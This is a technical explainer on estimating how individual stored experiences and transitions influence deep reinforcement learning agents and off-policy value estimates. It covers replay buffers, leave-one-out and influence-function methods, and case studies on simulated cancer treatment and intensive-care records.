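# Estimating how stored experiences influence deep reinforcement learning agents

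## Replay buffers and what it means for one experience to matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and often a second network predicts how well they will turn out. Many of these agents store recordings of past experience and train on them repeatedly. Data attribution, the study of how particular training data shaped a model, is unusual here because the recordings come from the agent's own earlier behaviour. One recording can change the agent, which then makes different recordings.

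### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment gives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is called a transition, or an experience. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from the start to the end of one episode. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent is trained to achieve a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

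A Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent usually corrects this estimate before it has seen the whole return, by training $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, a target that contains another of its own estimates. This is called bootstrapping, and the gap between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error. The mechanism is easy to see in a test from *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024), which uses a chain of 50 states where the only reward, 1, comes on the last transition, at the far right. Any value the other states acquire has to spread back from the record of that transition, one bootstrapped target at a time, and a mistake in the record would spread the same way.

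A replay buffer stores an agent's past transitions. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) describes the usual loop, in which the agent acts, adds the new transition to the buffer, updates its value function on a random batch from the buffer, and acts again. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. The usual capacity is a million transitions, which later work adopted from DQN, the 2015 agent that learned to play Atari games. DQN draws 32 transitions for every four it adds, so it trains on each transition eight times on average (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay*). Because the draws are random, about one transition in 3,000 leaves the buffer without ever having been in a batch.

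Chance also determines when a transition first affects training. Zhang and Sutton note that if the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size $m$, a new transition has a probability of $1-(1-1/m)^k$ of being drawn within $k$ steps. For a buffer of a million transitions and 100,000 steps, that is under 10%. A rare and important transition may therefore influence the agent late, and the delay affects which data the agent collects next. In their small test tasks, large buffers often slowed learning or prevented it. Practitioners still use large buffers, which according to *Endpoint Replay* (2026) are almost always the better choice for performance, with some exceptions, so a search for influential transitions may start with a million candidates.

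Agents that control something continuous, such as the joints of a robot, commonly use an actor-critic method. The critic is the Q-function and the actor is the policy. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, state the two updates in the form of a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient. The critic, with parameters $\phi$, takes gradient steps that reduce

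$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(y-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=r+\gamma Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a').$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over transitions from the buffer $\mathcal{B}$, and the current policy supplies the next action $a'$. The update is regression towards the bootstrapped target $y$. $Q_{\bar\phi}$ is a target network, a lagging copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting at every step. The actor, with parameters $\theta$, then takes gradient steps that increase

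$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\ a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big],$$

which moves the policy towards actions with a high Q-value. The reward in a transition appears only in the critic's update. It reaches the policy through the critic's values, and it reaches states that the transition never recorded through the targets of other transitions.

### Whose data the agent learns from

Because the policy keeps changing during training, a replay buffer holds data from many older policies. Algorithms that can learn from such data are called off-policy. On-policy algorithms assume that the data come from the current policy (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that they are usually biased when trained from a replay buffer. PPO and GRPO, which are often used to train language models, are on-policy and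 discard their data after brief use.

Offline training is more restrictive than off-policy training, though people often confuse the two. An off-policy agent usually gathers new transitions as it learns, whereas an offline agent has only a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the offline agent's task as extracting the best policy it can from that dataset. Off-policy evaluation is a smaller task that trains no new policy. It uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would do, which is useful in settings such as medicine, where trying the policy out could hurt someone.

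### Leave-one-out influence

The most direct way to define how much an experience matters is to take it away and see what changes. Let $e_i$ be one item in the buffer and $L$ some measure of the trained agent. The leave-one-out influence of $e_i$, in the form that Hiraoka and colleagues use, is

$$L(\text{agent trained without } e_i) - L(\text{agent trained with } e_i).$$

The meaning of a positive influence score depends on $L$. If $L$ is a loss, a positive score means the loss was higher without the experience, so the experience helped. If $L$ is the return, a positive score means the experience hurt. For example, if an agent earns a return of 1,000 with a transition in its buffer and 1,200 without it, the transition has an influence of +200 because including it lowered the return by 200.

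Other papers use the opposite sign convention. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review of attribution in supervised learning, scores an example by how the test loss changes as the example gains weight in training, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Comparing signs between two papers therefore requires checking both the measure and the direction of the change.

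### What to remove and what to measure

Two papers can use "the influence of an experience" for different quantities. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that disagreements in this literature usually come from this difference and have less to do with the quality of the estimates. Defining an attribution method requires three choices, none of which determines the others: which unit to remove, which target to measure, and what happens to the data that came after the removed item.

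The unit of experience may be a single transition, a group of transitions or a whole trajectory. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single use of a transition in one training batch. If an agent draws each transition about eight times, deleting a transition from the buffer removes it from about eight updates, while deleting one use removes it from only one. Larger units are useful because a buffer may hold many similar experiences. If it holds a hundred near-copies of the same fall, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the agent would behave quite differently without all hundred. A leave-one-out score near zero can therefore mean either that an experience was useless or that it had substitutes.

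Targets differ just as much. In off-policy evaluation, the natural target is the value estimate. For online agents, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) define two targets in *A Snapshot of Influence*, the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state and a stand-in for the return, which they use because raw returns are very noisy. Hiraoka and colleagues use training losses in some experiments, and the measured return or the error of the Q-function in others. The same transition can have quite different effects on each target. Suppose a driving agent once overtook recklessly without crashing. Training on that transition may make overtaking much more likely while lowering the return. Measured influence also depends on when it is measured. In a lunar-landing simulation, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful soon after the update but proved beneficial many rounds later.

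### What happens to the later data

Fixed-data removal takes out an item and leaves every other recorded item unchanged. Re-collection removal takes out the item and lets the changed agent collect its later data again. The distinction doesn't matter in supervised learning, since a photograph in the training set stays the same whatever the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the two methods can give different results because what the agent learns affects the data it collects later. *D'BEAST* (2026), which studies driving agents, uses fixed-data removal. It replays a log of updates in order, leaving some out, and acknowledges that this does not model how retraining would change exploration. Liu and colleagues define their leave-one-out quantity by re-collection, so it includes changes in later sampling.

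Rege proves that the two can have opposite signs. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options A and B, each with its own chance of paying out. The learner's whole state is $p$, the probability of choosing A. When A pays out, the log-odds of choosing A rise by the step size divided by $p$. When B pays out, they fall by the step size divided by $1-p$. If the chosen option doesn't pay out, $p$ stays the same.

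Suppose $p$ starts at 1/4, and the learner pulls A and gets a reward. With Rege's first step size, $p$ rises to 1/2. There is one more round, with a step size of 2, in which A always gives a reward and B gives one 99% of the time. Without the first update, $p$ would still be 1/4 at the start of this second round.

- Under fixed-data removal, the final probability of A goes up slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51 on average. The update rule gives bigger steps to less likely choices, so a recorded pull of A in the second round now counts for twice as much.
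- Under re-collection removal, the learner pulls A in the second round only a quarter of the time, where before it did so half the time. The final probability of A drops from 0.50 to 0.27.

By the first reckoning the opening pull made A very slightly less likely in the end, and by the second it made A much more likely. (Rege's theorem concerns small changes in the weight of the first update; these figures apply the same update rule to outright removal.)

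The reversal depends on the very large step size of 2. Rege shows that in the same bandit, with a small step size $\eta$ and a policy that stays away from certainty, the gap between the two kinds of influence shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$. The influences shrink only in proportion to $\eta$, so fixed-data removal becomes a good approximation. Deep agents also take small steps, but they take millions of them, and the data for each step depends on the earlier steps. Hu and colleagues warn that the error from ignoring this dependence may compound exponentially from round to round. How far the bandit result applies to deep agents has to be tested empirically.

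In general, further calculation on fixed data cannot determine what would happen if the data were collected again. Rege constructs environments that produce the same results under every possible fixed-data replay but different results under re-collection, because replaying a log gives no information about how new data would respond to a changed learner. The exception is when the learner affects the future only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those choices are known. One can then reweight the logged data by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to produce them, provided the log covers everything the changed learner might do.

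### A trap in retraining on a fixed buffer

Hiraoka and colleagues describe a brute-force procedure that trains new networks from scratch on the finished buffer minus one experience, then subtracts the original agent's score from the new agent's. Because the original agent built that buffer by acting and the new agent learns without acting, the comparison mixes the effect of the missing experience with the effect of learning passively.

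That second effect can be very large. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, one agent played and learned as usual. The other had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and it trained on the same batches in the same order without choosing any actions during training. The passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for their partners. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In four games examined closely, giving the passive agent its partner's bootstrapped targets closed only a small part of the performance gap.

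Different starting weights do not fully explain the passive agent's poor performance. In a variant of the experiment, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the frozen original continued to generate. Its performance still decayed quickly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to wrong extrapolation. The network overestimates the value of actions that are rare in the data, and an agent that never acts cannot collect the data that would correct those estimates.

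To correct leave-one-out scores, one can also retrain an agent on the complete buffer, with the same starting weights and random draws, and use it as the baseline for the agent retrained without the experience. The system in *D'BEAST* already has such a baseline because it stores its Q-values in a table, and replaying every logged update reproduces the trained table exactly.

### Why nobody retrains for every item

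Even in supervised learning, computing leave-one-out influence requires retraining once for each training example. Zhu and Cangelosi call this computationally prohibitive for large datasets, and the usual alternative is the influence function, which replaces removal with a derivative with respect to the example's weight. The problem is worse with replay because the number of items grows with the length of training. Hiraoka and colleagues point out that a typical agent adds one transition to its buffer per training iteration, so the buffer holds about $I$ items after $I$ iterations. Retraining for $I$ iterations for each item therefore takes about $I^2$ iterations in total.

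$I$ typically ranges from a thousand to a million. At ten iterations a second, a thousand items would take a little over a day. A million items would take a trillion iterations, or more than 3,000 years. Removing transitions in groups of 5,000, as Hiraoka and colleagues do in practice, cuts the time for a million items to about 230 days, but no longer shows which transition in a group was responsible. These estimates assume fixed-data removal with one run per item. Re-collection removal needs new interaction with the environment in every run, and because runs differ by chance, a reliable score for one transition would need several runs.

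### Why replay priority does not measure influence

One widely known technique already attaches a number to every transition in the buffer. Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced, abandons uniform sampling and draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},\qquad p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the transition's most recent temporal-difference error, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every transition in play, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the errors count. (A second version uses the rank of the error.) It is tempting to read a high priority as high influence.

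Priority, however, estimates how useful a transition will be for the next update, whereas influence is the effect the transition has already had on the agent. Schaul and colleagues would ideally rank transitions by how much the agent can learn from them in its current state, and they use the size of the error as a stand-in. Priority and influence can differ greatly in their own test environment, where the agent must choose the right action $n$ times in a row to reach the only reward. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so the buffer may contain a single success among a great many failures. Once the agent has learned that success thoroughly, its error and therefore its priority are near zero. Yet an agent retrained without that success would have no evidence that a reward exists.

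Errors can also stay high for reasons unrelated to usefulness. If a reward is random, its transition keeps producing errors however often the agent replays it, and Schaul and colleagues concede that the measure is problematic for transitions the agent cannot learn to predict. The stored errors also go stale, because the algorithm updates an error only when it draws that transition. The formula uses the absolute error, so it does not distinguish helpful experiences from harmful ones. Hiraoka and colleagues also object that prioritised replay offers no efficient way to estimate an experience's influence in hindsight, or to switch that influence off.

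Prioritised replay has a mixed record as a training technique. In the original experiments, adding it to DQN raised the score on 41 of 49 Atari games and increased the median score from 48% to 106% of the human level. Panahi and colleagues later tested several versions on simpler control tasks and found none that consistently beat uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues suggested using a by-product of the method, the total number of times the agent replays a transition, as a rough indication of that transition's usefulness. This count comes closer to a record of influence, but it would also be high for a transition with an unpredictable reward.

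## Removing single transitions from off-policy evaluation, computed exactly

Off-policy evaluation is the simplest setting for computing leave-one-out influence. The dataset and the policy under evaluation are both fixed, so fixed-data and re-collection removal are the same. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) derived formulas for how much a value estimate changes when any one transition is removed. They wanted to use hospital records to judge treatment policies that nobody had yet tried on patients. Such records contain measurement errors and omit some of the reasons for doctors' decisions. The usual error bounds are often too loose to help or depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. A doctor doesn't have time to check thousands of transitions but could check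 the few that affect the estimate most.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling

Gottesman and colleagues mainly study an estimator called fitted Q-evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced. It estimates the Q-function of a policy $\pi$ from recorded transitions in four steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary Q-function, $Q_0$.
2. For each recorded transition $i$, compute the target $r_i+\gamma Q_{k-1}(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$.
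3. Fit a new Q-function, $Q_k$, to these targets by regression, with the recorded states and actions as inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ reaches a chosen number $K$, then average $Q_K(s,\pi(s))$ over the starting states.

The targets are bootstrapped, like those of the critic in an actor-critic agent, but the policy stays fixed. Each target uses the action $\pi$ would choose next, regardless of what the doctor did, so records of the doctor's decisions provide information about $\pi$. Each repetition carries information about rewards one step further back, so $K$ should be at least the length of the longest trajectory.

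Importance sampling does without a Q-function. It takes the return $g_n$ of each recorded trajectory and multiplies it by a weight

$$w_n=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. The estimate $\hat v$ is the average of $w_n g_n$ over all $N$ trajectories. Trajectories that $\pi$ would have produced more often than $\pi_b$ did therefore count for more. These weights can become enormous. If doctors agree with a deterministic policy half the time at each of ten decisions, a trajectory on which they agree throughout has a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero.

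Le and colleagues note that importance sampling is unbiased but often has high variance, while regression methods can be biased but have much lower variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the two.

### Total, individual and normalised influence

Let $\hat v$ be the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ the estimate from the same data without transition $j$. Gottesman and colleagues define the total influence of the transition as

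$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v.$$

A positive influence means that removing the transition raises the estimate. The individual influence, $I_{i,j}$, is the change that the removal causes in the estimated Q-value of one recorded state and action, $(s_i,a_i)$. The total influence is the average of the individual influences over the initial transitions in which the recorded action matches the policy's choice.

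They divide the size of the total influence by the size of the estimate, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$, and in their experiments they flag a transition for review when this normalised influence is above 5%. The percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the estimate is -0.5, a change of 0.03 is 6% and crosses the threshold. If a constant bonus raised every return by 10, the same change would be about 0.3%. The bonus would change the number of flagged transitions without changing their ranking.

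### The nearest-neighbour formula

The simplest version of fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of a state-action pair by averaging targets over its neighbours, the recorded transitions with the same action and a starting state within a fixed distance. The target of transition $j$ is $y_j=r_j+\gamma\hat q'_j$, where $\hat q'_j$ is the estimated value of taking the action $\pi$ would choose in the next state. The estimate $\hat q_i$ for transition $i$ is the average of $y$ over the $N_i$ neighbours of $(s_i,a_i)$. Removing transition $j$ can change this average in two ways.

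The direct route applies when $j$ is itself one of the $N_i$ neighbours. The average loses the term $y_j$ and changes by

$$\frac{\hat q_i-y_j}{N_i-1}.$$

The change is large if $y_j$ was far from the average or if there were few neighbours. The denominator cannot be zero, because every transition is its own neighbour and $i$ remains after $j$ is removed.

Propagation is the route through earlier states. Suppose that transition $k$ leads to a state where $\pi$ would choose $j$'s action, and that this state is close to the one where $j$ starts. The estimate $\hat q'_k$ is an average that includes $y_j$. If that average has $N'_k$ terms, removing $j$ changes it by $(\hat q'_k-y_j)/(N'_k-1)$, and the target for $k$ changes by $\gamma$ times as much. A change in the reward $r_k$ would have the same effect, and the effect of a reward on any value is easy to calculate because the values are linear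 in the rewards:

$$\hat{\mathbf q}=\Phi\,\mathbf r,\qquad \Phi=M\big(I+\gamma M'+\gamma^2M'^2+\dots\big).$$

Here $M$ is the matrix that averages over the neighbours of each recorded state and action, and $M'$ is the matrix that averages over the neighbours of each next state and the policy's action there. The entry $\Phi_{ik}$ is how much $\hat q_i$ rises when $r_k$ rises by one. Adding the two routes gives the individual influence,

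$$I_{i,j}=\mathbb 1[j\text{ is a neighbour of }i]\,\frac{\hat q_i-y_j}{N_i-1}+\sum_k \gamma\,\Phi_{ik}\,\frac{\hat q'_k-y_j}{N'_k-1},$$

where the sum runs over the transitions $k$ that lead into $j$'s neighbourhood.

Suppose that state A leads to state B with a reward of 0, and that the data contain two transitions from B, which end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0. With a discount of 0.9, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.45. Removing the ending with a reward of 1 changes the value of B by $(0.5-1)/(2-1)=-0.5$ and the value of A by $0.9\times(-0.5)=-0.45$, so A is worth 0. Removing the other ending instead raises the value of A to 0.9. Neither ending is a neighbour of the transition at A, so removing either one affects A's value only by propagation through B.

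The sum needs a separate rule when $j$ is the only neighbour ($N'_k=1$), because the denominator would be zero. Removing $j$ then leaves nothing to average, so the estimator sets $\hat q'_k$ to 0. The estimate falls from $y_j$ to 0, and the correct term is therefore $-\gamma\Phi_{ik}y_j$. The published formula has $+\gamma\Phi_{ik}\hat q_j$, which has the wrong sign, although the accompanying text correctly describes a fall to zero. It also uses $\hat q_j$, the average over all of $j$'s neighbours, which may differ from $y_j$. If B's only record is the ending with a reward of 1, A is worth 0.9, and removing that record should lower A's value to 0, but the published formula gives 1.8.

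The formula is also not always exact, because it takes $\Phi$ from the complete dataset, although removing $j$ changes some of the averages from which $\Phi$ is built. This makes no difference if the data never lead back to $j$'s neighbourhood, as in the example of A and B, but it can cause a large error if they do. Suppose a state has two records, one that returns to the same state with no reward and one that ends the episode with a reward of 1. At a discount of 0.9, the state is worth about 0.91. Removing the second record leaves only the loop, so the value falls to zero, but the formula predicts a fall of only 0.17. Intensive-care patients may return to a condition much like an earlier one, so influences computed this way from hospital data may be approximate. Gottesman and colleagues report no comparison between the formula and brute-force removal.

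Once the evaluation is done, the formula gives each transition's influence in roughly constant time, and scoring every transition takes less computation than the evaluation itself.

To illustrate what makes a transition influential, Gottesman and colleagues simulated an agent walking across a plane towards a rewarding area. They thinned out the data in two regions and generated new data 200 times. Transitions in the thinned region on the way to the reward had much more influence than those in a densely recorded region. Transitions in the other thinned region, from which the agent reached no reward, had extremely low influence even though their neighbours were just as scarce.

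### The linear formula

A linear Q-function multiplies a list of $D$ features of the state and action, $\psi(s,a)$, by a list of coefficients, $\beta$. Write $\psi_j$ for the features of transition $j$'s recorded state and action, and $\psi'_j$ for those of its next state and the policy's action there. The fitted coefficients solve $C\beta=b$, where

$$C=\sum_j \psi_j(\psi_j-\gamma\psi'_j)^\top,\qquad b=\sum_j r_j\psi_j.$$

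(The discount appears only once in the correct equation. Gottesman and colleagues include it in their definition of the next-state features and then multiply by it again.)

Removing transition $j$ takes one term out of each sum. Solving the new equations normally means inverting a $D\times D$ matrix again for every transition. The change to $C$, however, consists of two matrices of rank one, meaning that each is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse after a change of this kind. Gottesman and colleagues apply it once for $-\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ and once for $+\gamma\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$:

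$$B_j=C^{-1}+\frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\psi_j^\top C^{-1}}{1-\psi_j^\top C^{-1}\psi_j},\qquad
C_{-j}^{-1}=B_j-\frac{\gamma B_j\psi_j\psi_j'^\top B_j}{1+\gamma\psi_j'^\top B_j\psi_j}.$$

The new coefficients are $\beta_{-j}=C_{-j}^{-1}(b-r_j\psi_j)$, and multiplying the change in coefficients by the features of any state and action gives the individual influence.

Since both changes contain the same column, $\psi_j$, one update can replace the two. The algebra then simplifies to

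$$\beta_{-j}-\beta=-\,\frac{\delta_j\,C^{-1}\psi_j}{1-(\psi_j-\gamma\psi'_j)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j},\qquad \delta_j=r_j+\gamma\psi_j'^\top\beta-\psi_j^\top\beta.$$

$\delta_j$ is the temporal-difference error, whose size prioritised replay uses to decide which transitions to draw. In the linear case, influence is this error multiplied by a factor that reflects how much other data there is about similar states, so a modest error where data are scarce may matter more than a large one where they are plentiful. With one feature for A and one for B, the formula gives the same change of -0.45 as before. It also gives the correct fall of 0.91 in the example with the loop, because it makes no assumption about whether the data return to the same state.

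The result is exact for the solution of the linear equations, which may differ from what the four-step procedure returns. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that linear fitted Q methods and temporal-difference learning solve the same equations iteratively, and that either can fail to converge when the other succeeds. The formula also fails if the removed transition is the only source of information about some feature, because the remaining equations have no unique solution.

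### The importance-sampling formula

Importance sampling uses whole trajectories, so the natural unit of removal is a trajectory. The estimate is a plain average, and taking one item out of an average changes it by

$$I_j=\frac{\hat v-w_jg_j}{N-1}.$$

Suppose four trajectories have weighted returns of 10, 2, 2 and 2, so the estimate is their average, 4. Removing the trajectory with a return of 10 changes the estimate by $(4-10)/3=-2$, a normalised influence of 50%. Removing one of the others changes it by $(4-2)/3$, or about +0.67.

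A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. If $W$ is that sum, removing trajectory $j$ changes the estimate by

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\,(\hat v-g_j).$$

Suppose all four trajectories in the example had an unweighted return of 2, and weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1. Weighted importance sampling then estimates the value as 2, and removing the trajectory with a weight of 5 doesn't change the estimate. Under ordinary importance sampling, the same trajectory accounted for half the estimate.

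Influence therefore depends on both the dataset and the estimator. Gottesman and colleagues also found this when they applied three estimators to one dataset from a cancer simulator: ordinary importance sampling, weighted importance sampling, and a version that weights each reward separately. The five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator. A record with little influence on one estimate could still be badly wrong and dominate another estimate.

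These formulas treat the weights as fixed, but in hospital data nobody knows the doctors' exact probabilities of choosing each treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), for example, estimates the behaviour policy from logged clinician actions. If the removed trajectory was used to fit those probabilities, removing it would also change the weights of the other trajectories, which the formulas don't account for.

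### From scores to a diagnosis

Gottesman and colleagues turn the scores into rules for deciding whether to trust an estimate:

- If no transition exceeds the threshold, the evaluation appears reliable, as far as influence can tell.
- If some do, an expert judges whether each is representative, meaning that the recorded action would plausibly lead from the first state to the second. If all of them pass, the estimate keeps some credibility. If one looks like an error, the analyst can reject the estimate, remove the transition and recompute, or restrict the conclusion to patients whose estimates do not depend on it.
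- If an influential transition leads to a state where the data contain no neighbours for the policy's next action, nobody can evaluate the policy from these data. No expert needs to confirm this, but the dead end shows which data are missing.

The rule about dead ends applies only to neighbour-based estimators. A linear Q-function produces a value for any state and action, however far they are from the data, and removing one transition changes the coefficients used for every state and action. The rule is especially important because the neighbour-based estimator gives a dead end a value of zero. If all rewards are zero or negative, missing data would look like the best possible outcome.

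Influential transitions often come in sequences. Where data are sparse, each transition may be the only link between the one before it and the one after it. Removing any link cuts the earlier states off from the reward at the end, so each link can have the same influence as the whole chain. Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing the expert only one transition from such a chain to save time. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because five links with an influence of 20% each may all reflect the same 20%.

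### The cancer simulator

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the rules on simulated tumour growth, where they could calculate a policy's true value and therefore the error of each estimate. The policy being evaluated gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30. They present four datasets, generated by a behaviour policy that mostly followed the same plan but sometimes acted at random.

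| Simulated data | Error of the estimate | Flagged transitions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data, predictable tumours | under 1% | none | appears reliable |
| Less data, predictable tumours | 38% | a sequence that stops at a dead end | policy cannot be evaluated |
| Some randomness in tumour growth | 8% | several, all close to the expected course | an expert would accept them |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | several that start normally and then depart sharply from the expected course | an expert would reject the estimate |

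The first two diagnoses needed no expert. The rules flagged transitions in both of the last two cases, so the scores alone could not separate an error of 8% from one of 23%. Telling them apart required a clinician to recognise which patients were atypical, and Gottesman and colleagues inferred what a clinician would say. Four illustrative datasets also cannot show how often the rules would miss a bad estimate or raise a false alarm.

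### The intensive-care study

The second experiment involved real records and a practising intensive-care doctor. Gottesman and colleagues selected 1,733 admissions with probable acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) from the public MIMIC-III database. They used 346 to construct a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. At each decision, the policy recommended the treatment doctors had chosen most often in the 50 most similar recorded states. The 16 possible treatments combined four dose levels of intravenous fluid with four of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward ranged from -1 at very low pressure to 0 at normal pressure.

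At the 5% threshold, the analysis flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand. Gottesman and colleagues discuss two of them in detail.

One transition had a normalised influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure appeared to have dropped sharply, yet the staff had given no treatment. The doctor saw stable pressure, normal urine output and an alert patient in the surrounding hours, and concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. The researchers had prepared the data so that each state recorded the lowest pressure since the previous decision, which made such a reading especially damaging because it alone could set the recorded value. When they replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, the repeated analysis no longer flagged the transition.

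The other transition showed a patient whose consciousness and blood pressure were both deteriorating, but treatment started only at the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to an error in the recorded times. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also lost its high influence.

In both cases influence analysis led the doctor to a suspicious record that would have been very hard to find by reading all 6,863. This is good evidence that the method can find errors in data, but weaker evidence that the corrected value estimate is more accurate, because nobody knows the true value of the policy. A fall in a record's influence after a correction means only that the estimate depends less on that record. Only one doctor, a collaborator on the project, did the review, and the paper doesn't report a clinical judgment on the other four transitions.

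The choice of 5% is also a convention. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) warns that rules of thumb for influence can flag stable results and miss real problems, and proposes comparing the largest observed influence with what ordinary sampling variation would produce. A 5% change from removing one trajectory would be unremarkable in a dataset of ten but alarming in a dataset of ten thousand. The percentage also depends on the reward scale. In the hypotension study, the best possible value is zero, so a better policy has an estimate closer to zero, and the same absolute change is a larger percentage of it.

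### Why low influence does not prove an estimate sound

Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can be wrong without depending much on any single record. The clearest example is a bias that runs through the whole dataset. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used fitted Q-evaluation to compare a learned treatment policy with doctors' decisions for 44,894 stroke patients. The standard analysis favoured the learned policy by 0.0069 ($p=0.048$), and adding a penalty for early deterioration increased the advantage to 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$).

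The reward, however, was mostly based on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were when they arrived. Sicker patients also received different treatment, so the effect of severity could look like an effect of treatment. After Rhee used a separate model to predict outcomes from patients' initial condition and subtracted those predictions, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant ($p=0.291$). Rhee did not compute influences, but they would probably not have exposed the problem, because removing one record does not remove a bias shared by thousands.

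A small group of records can also matter jointly when no record in it matters much alone. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, describe a trial of small loans in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households produces a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. They show that adding up individual scores can fail to find such groups even in ordinary linear regression, because one outlier can hide the effect of another. In their tests, the only method that never failed was to remove the most influential point, refit the model, and repeat.

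*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a counterexample even to that method. In its dataset of five points, the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a procedure that starts by removing that point can never find the right set. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since checking all sets of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the exact answer for a single regression coefficient. Gottesman and colleagues score only single removals, so a dataset could pass their 5% test and still depend on a few similar patients.

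When data are sparse, the estimate can also be wrong even though the influence scores are low. In the simulation of the walking agent, transitions had almost no influence where the recorded paths led to no reward. If the data lacked a rewarding path that existed there, the estimate would be wrong and the influence scores would still be low.

### What the closed forms lose with a deep network

Both closed forms for fitted Q-evaluation depend on a simple relationship between data and values. With nearest neighbours, a value is an average, which is easy to recompute after removing an item. With a linear Q-function, the coefficients solve a set of equations, and removing a transition changes those equations in a simple way. A deep network's weights, however, enter the Q-function nonlinearly, and training may settle on different weights depending on the random starting point and the order of the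 batches. A deep network has no matrix $C$ whose inverse one could update, so exact removal again means retraining the network for every transition.

The effect of removing a transition also becomes less definite. In *DT²* (2026), fitted Q-evaluation uses a target network, so the result may depend on how often the algorithm updates it. For each policy, the sepsis treatment study averages three models with different starting weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) chose among 24 configurations of network size, regularisation and training length, and the best choice differed between environments. A leave-one-out comparison therefore has to hold the configuration, starting weights and random draws fixed.

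The rule about dead ends no longer applies either, because a network, like a linear function, returns a value for any state and action. As long as the weights stay fixed, the importance-sampling formula is unaffected because it uses no Q-function.

The linear result also applies in part to neural networks. They typically end in a linear layer, as Wu and colleagues note, so one could freeze the layers below it and treat its inputs as the features $\psi$. The formula would then give the exact effect of a removal on the last layer's solution, but would leave out the transition's effect on the frozen layers during their earlier training.

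## First-order influence: how small data changes move a value estimate

The exact removal formulas work only when the estimate is an average or the solution of linear equations. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, applies to many more models because it is based on slightly changing a data item's weight rather than removing it entirely. It is the rate at which a result changes with that weight, and extrapolating from this rate gives an estimate of the effect of removing the item.

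### Differentiating through the fit

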